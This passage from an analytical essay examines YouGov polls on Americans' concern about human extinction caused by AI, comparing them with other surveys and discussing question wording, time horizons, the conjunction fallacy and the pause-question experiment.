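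This result is compatible with YouGov's 46%, because people can be sincerely concerned about something when a pollster raises it and rarely think about it otherwise. But it does mean that "worries" in the headline should not suggest that nearly half the country was preoccupied with AI.

The same contrast appears when people have to set priorities. In one survey by Coleman and colleagues, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When another group ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

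### Likely by when?

Because YouGov's likelihood question had no time limit, someone who expected AI to end humanity in 2030 and someone who expected it in 50,000 years could both answer "very likely".

Within two weeks of YouGov's second poll, Rethink Priorities ran a survey that asked about extinction within set time limits. It estimated that 9% of US adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The most common answer was "Not at all likely".

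These figures are far below YouGov's 44%, but the time limit may not be the only reason. The surveys used different samples and answer options, and some people who would call an event "somewhat likely" might not call it "moderately likely". The two Rethink Priorities figures are better evidence of the time limit's effect, because the sample and answer options were the same. Extending the limit from 10 to 50 years more than doubled the share. YouGov's 44% is therefore weak evidence of how many Americans expected AI to end humanity in their own lifetimes.

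People could have understated the risk for fear of seeming unhinged, or overstated it for fear of seeming naive. Rethink Priorities therefore asked them to guess how many other Americans thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, since people may be more honest about others' opinions than about their own. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, compared with the 9% who said so themselves. Some people may have hidden their belief, but respondents may equally have overestimated how many others held it.

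### Was it the conjunction fallacy?

YouGov claimed a conjunction fallacy because fewer citizens were concerned about extinction in general (43%) than about several specific causes, including AI (46%) and nuclear weapons (66%). At least 23% of respondents must therefore have said they were concerned about nuclear extinction without saying so about extinction in general. For AI, the figure is at least 3%.

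The fallacy is a mistake about probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, start from the rule that

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

where P is the probability of an event. The rule holds because A happens every time A and B happen together. In the best-known example of the fallacy, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who studied philosophy. Many then say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

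Extinction by AI requires both that the human race ends and that AI is the cause, so it cannot be more probable than extinction overall. But YouGov compared levels of concern, and whether the same limit applies depends on what people mean by "concern".

If concern is the probability of an event multiplied by how bad it would be, then concern about extinction in general is the sum of the concern about each cause. Concern about one cause still can't be greater than concern about extinction in general, unless some kinds of extinction would be good.

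The rule does not apply if people are rating how bad the event would be if it happened. Suppose someone gives nuclear extinction a 1% chance and rates it 10 for badness. They give a slow, painless decline in births a 9% chance and rate it 2. If these are the only ways humanity could end, the average badness of extinction is

(0.01 × 10 + 0.09 × 2) / 0.10 = 2.8

A respondent can, without contradiction, be more concerned about nuclear extinction than about extinction in general, just as someone can be afraid of sharks but not of the sea. If concern is a feeling, it doesn't have to follow the laws of probability.

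The likelihood answers would have been a better test for the fallacy. In those answers, 70% of respondents thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 51% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years. Even these answers could be consistent, because a nuclear war could end humanity more than a thousand years from now. The best comparison would be with YouGov's question about the next million years, but YouGov left that result out of its article.

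A simpler explanation is that naming a cause brings it to mind. "The end of the human race" is hard to picture, but most people can picture a nuclear war. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler similarly proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that an event seems more probable when its description spells out the ways it could happen. In one experiment, people put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Others judged cancer, heart attacks and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

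That theory is also about probability, but the same process could easily affect concern. This part of YouGov's explanation is more convincing than the label it chose.

The order of the questions could also have produced the pattern. YouGov always asked about extinction in general before it asked about particular causes, so respondents had thought about the subject for longer by the time they reached AI. To separate the two effects, YouGov could have asked half the sample the general question after the list. If concern about extinction in general had risen to 66% or more, that would have meant the list reminded people of dangers they had overlooked. In 2026, Coleman and colleagues still listed a direct comparison of general and single-cause questions as future work.

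If naming a cause raises concern, it probably does so for all nine, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. The 46% figure for AI would then be the share of Americans who say they are concerned once someone has raised the subject.

### What probability do people have in mind?

Verbal answers also hide large differences in how probable people think extinction is. In YouGov's second poll, 34% thought the end of the human race was at least somewhat likely within a hundred years. One person may use "somewhat likely" for a 60% chance and another for a 5% chance, because 5% is a lot for the end of the world.

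Coleman and colleagues asked for percentages instead. They surveyed 185 Americans in July 2022 and 251 in March 2024, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction within a hundred years was 5% both times. The averages were much higher, 20% and 15%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

These results suggest that some of YouGov's respondents called extinction "somewhat likely" when they thought its chance was below 50%. If all of the 34% had meant a chance above 50%, the average estimate would have been at least 17%, even if everyone else had answered zero. One of the two averages is below 17% and the other is only slightly above it. The comparison is rough, because Coleman and colleagues used small samples from Prolific and ran their surveys in different years than YouGov did.

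Percentage estimates are not very reliable either. In another experiment, some participants took a 10 to 15 minute course on weighing the probability of an event against its consequences. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, compared with 12% among people who had not taken it. The course taught a method of reasoning, so a difference this large suggests that many people had no firm estimate to begin with.

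The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect. It surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, it gave the chances of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked for the chance of extinction as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller. For extinction by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

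The examples of rare events may have lowered the answers, just as a percentage scale may raise them. Either way, converting YouGov's 44% into a probability would be a mistake. The poll is better at showing which dangers people take more seriously than others.

### The test of the pause question

YouGov ran one randomized experiment on wording, for the question about a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. Respondents in the second poll saw one of three versions. One version gave no arguments. Another repeated the wording of the first poll, which mentioned technology leaders who feared "profound risks". The third added that critics thought the pause letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could bring enormous benefits.

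| Wording of the pause question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Second poll, no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Second poll, supporters' fears only | 61% | 19% |
| Second poll, supporters and critics | 60% | 20% |
| First poll, supporters' fears only | 69% | 13% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, "at least for the wording tested". With about 333 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference in support is about 7.5 points before weighting. The experiment therefore rules out a very large effect, but a moderate one of five points could easily have gone undetected.

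All three groups had also just answered questions about whether AI would end the human race, so even those who read no arguments had been thinking about the worst possible outcome. This may have made the three versions more alike than in a separate survey.

With the same wording, support was eight points lower in the second poll than in the first, slightly more than chance would usually produce even after allowing for weighting. The earlier questions, the date or the switch to polling citizens may have mattered more than the arguments in the question.

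Rethink Priorities found less support for a pause, with 51% in favor and 25% opposed. Its question mentioned "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, and included the view of others who disagreed. It also offered a neutral option, which 20% chose. Among those who took a side, 67% supported a pause, compared with 72% to 76% for YouGov's three versions. More people therefore supported a pause than opposed it under several wordings, although the level of support varied.

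The pause question's robustness to wording does not show that the extinction question is equally robust, because YouGov never randomly varied the extinction question's wording. A six-month pause is a specific proposal that people can support or oppose. Concern about extinction has no such clear meaning, so a small change in wording can more easily change how people understand the question.

Polls that ask similar questions about AI can get very different answers. When Monmouth University asked in January 2023 whether AI would do more good or more harm, 9% of US adults expected more good. In a Rethink Priorities poll three months later, 48% did. Rethink Priorities noted that Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made people imagine something hostile. The two polls also offered different answer options, and Monmouth's sample was smaller, so the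 description may not explain the whole difference.

### The same question in another survey

The closest check on the extinction question is the academic survey in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, which polled 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023 and found 51.5% at least somewhat concerned. That differs from YouGov's first poll by 5.5 points. The researchers did not test this difference, but a rough calculation from the sample sizes gives a margin of error of about three points, or four with an allowance for weighting, so the gap is probably not due to chance alone.

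The question was worded the same way, so something else must explain the difference in results. The researchers recruited respondents from other online panels, and their survey contained 111 questions, many about advanced AI. It began with a definition of "robots/AIs" that included virtual copies of human brains and machines that might exist only in the future. Their respondents may therefore have had something more powerful in mind than YouGov's did. Prominent researchers also warned publicly about extinction while the survey was under way.

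The survey also repeated the pause question. Support for a pause was 69.1% with YouGov's original wording and 65.9% when the question gave the critics' view instead.

When YouGov repeated its question in November 2023, total concern had fallen to 43%, and the share who were "not at all concerned" had risen from 17% in the first poll to 23%. The same wording gave results between 43% and 51.5% within eight months. "Nearly half" fairly describes that range, but the exact figure depended on who asked, when they asked and what else was in the survey.
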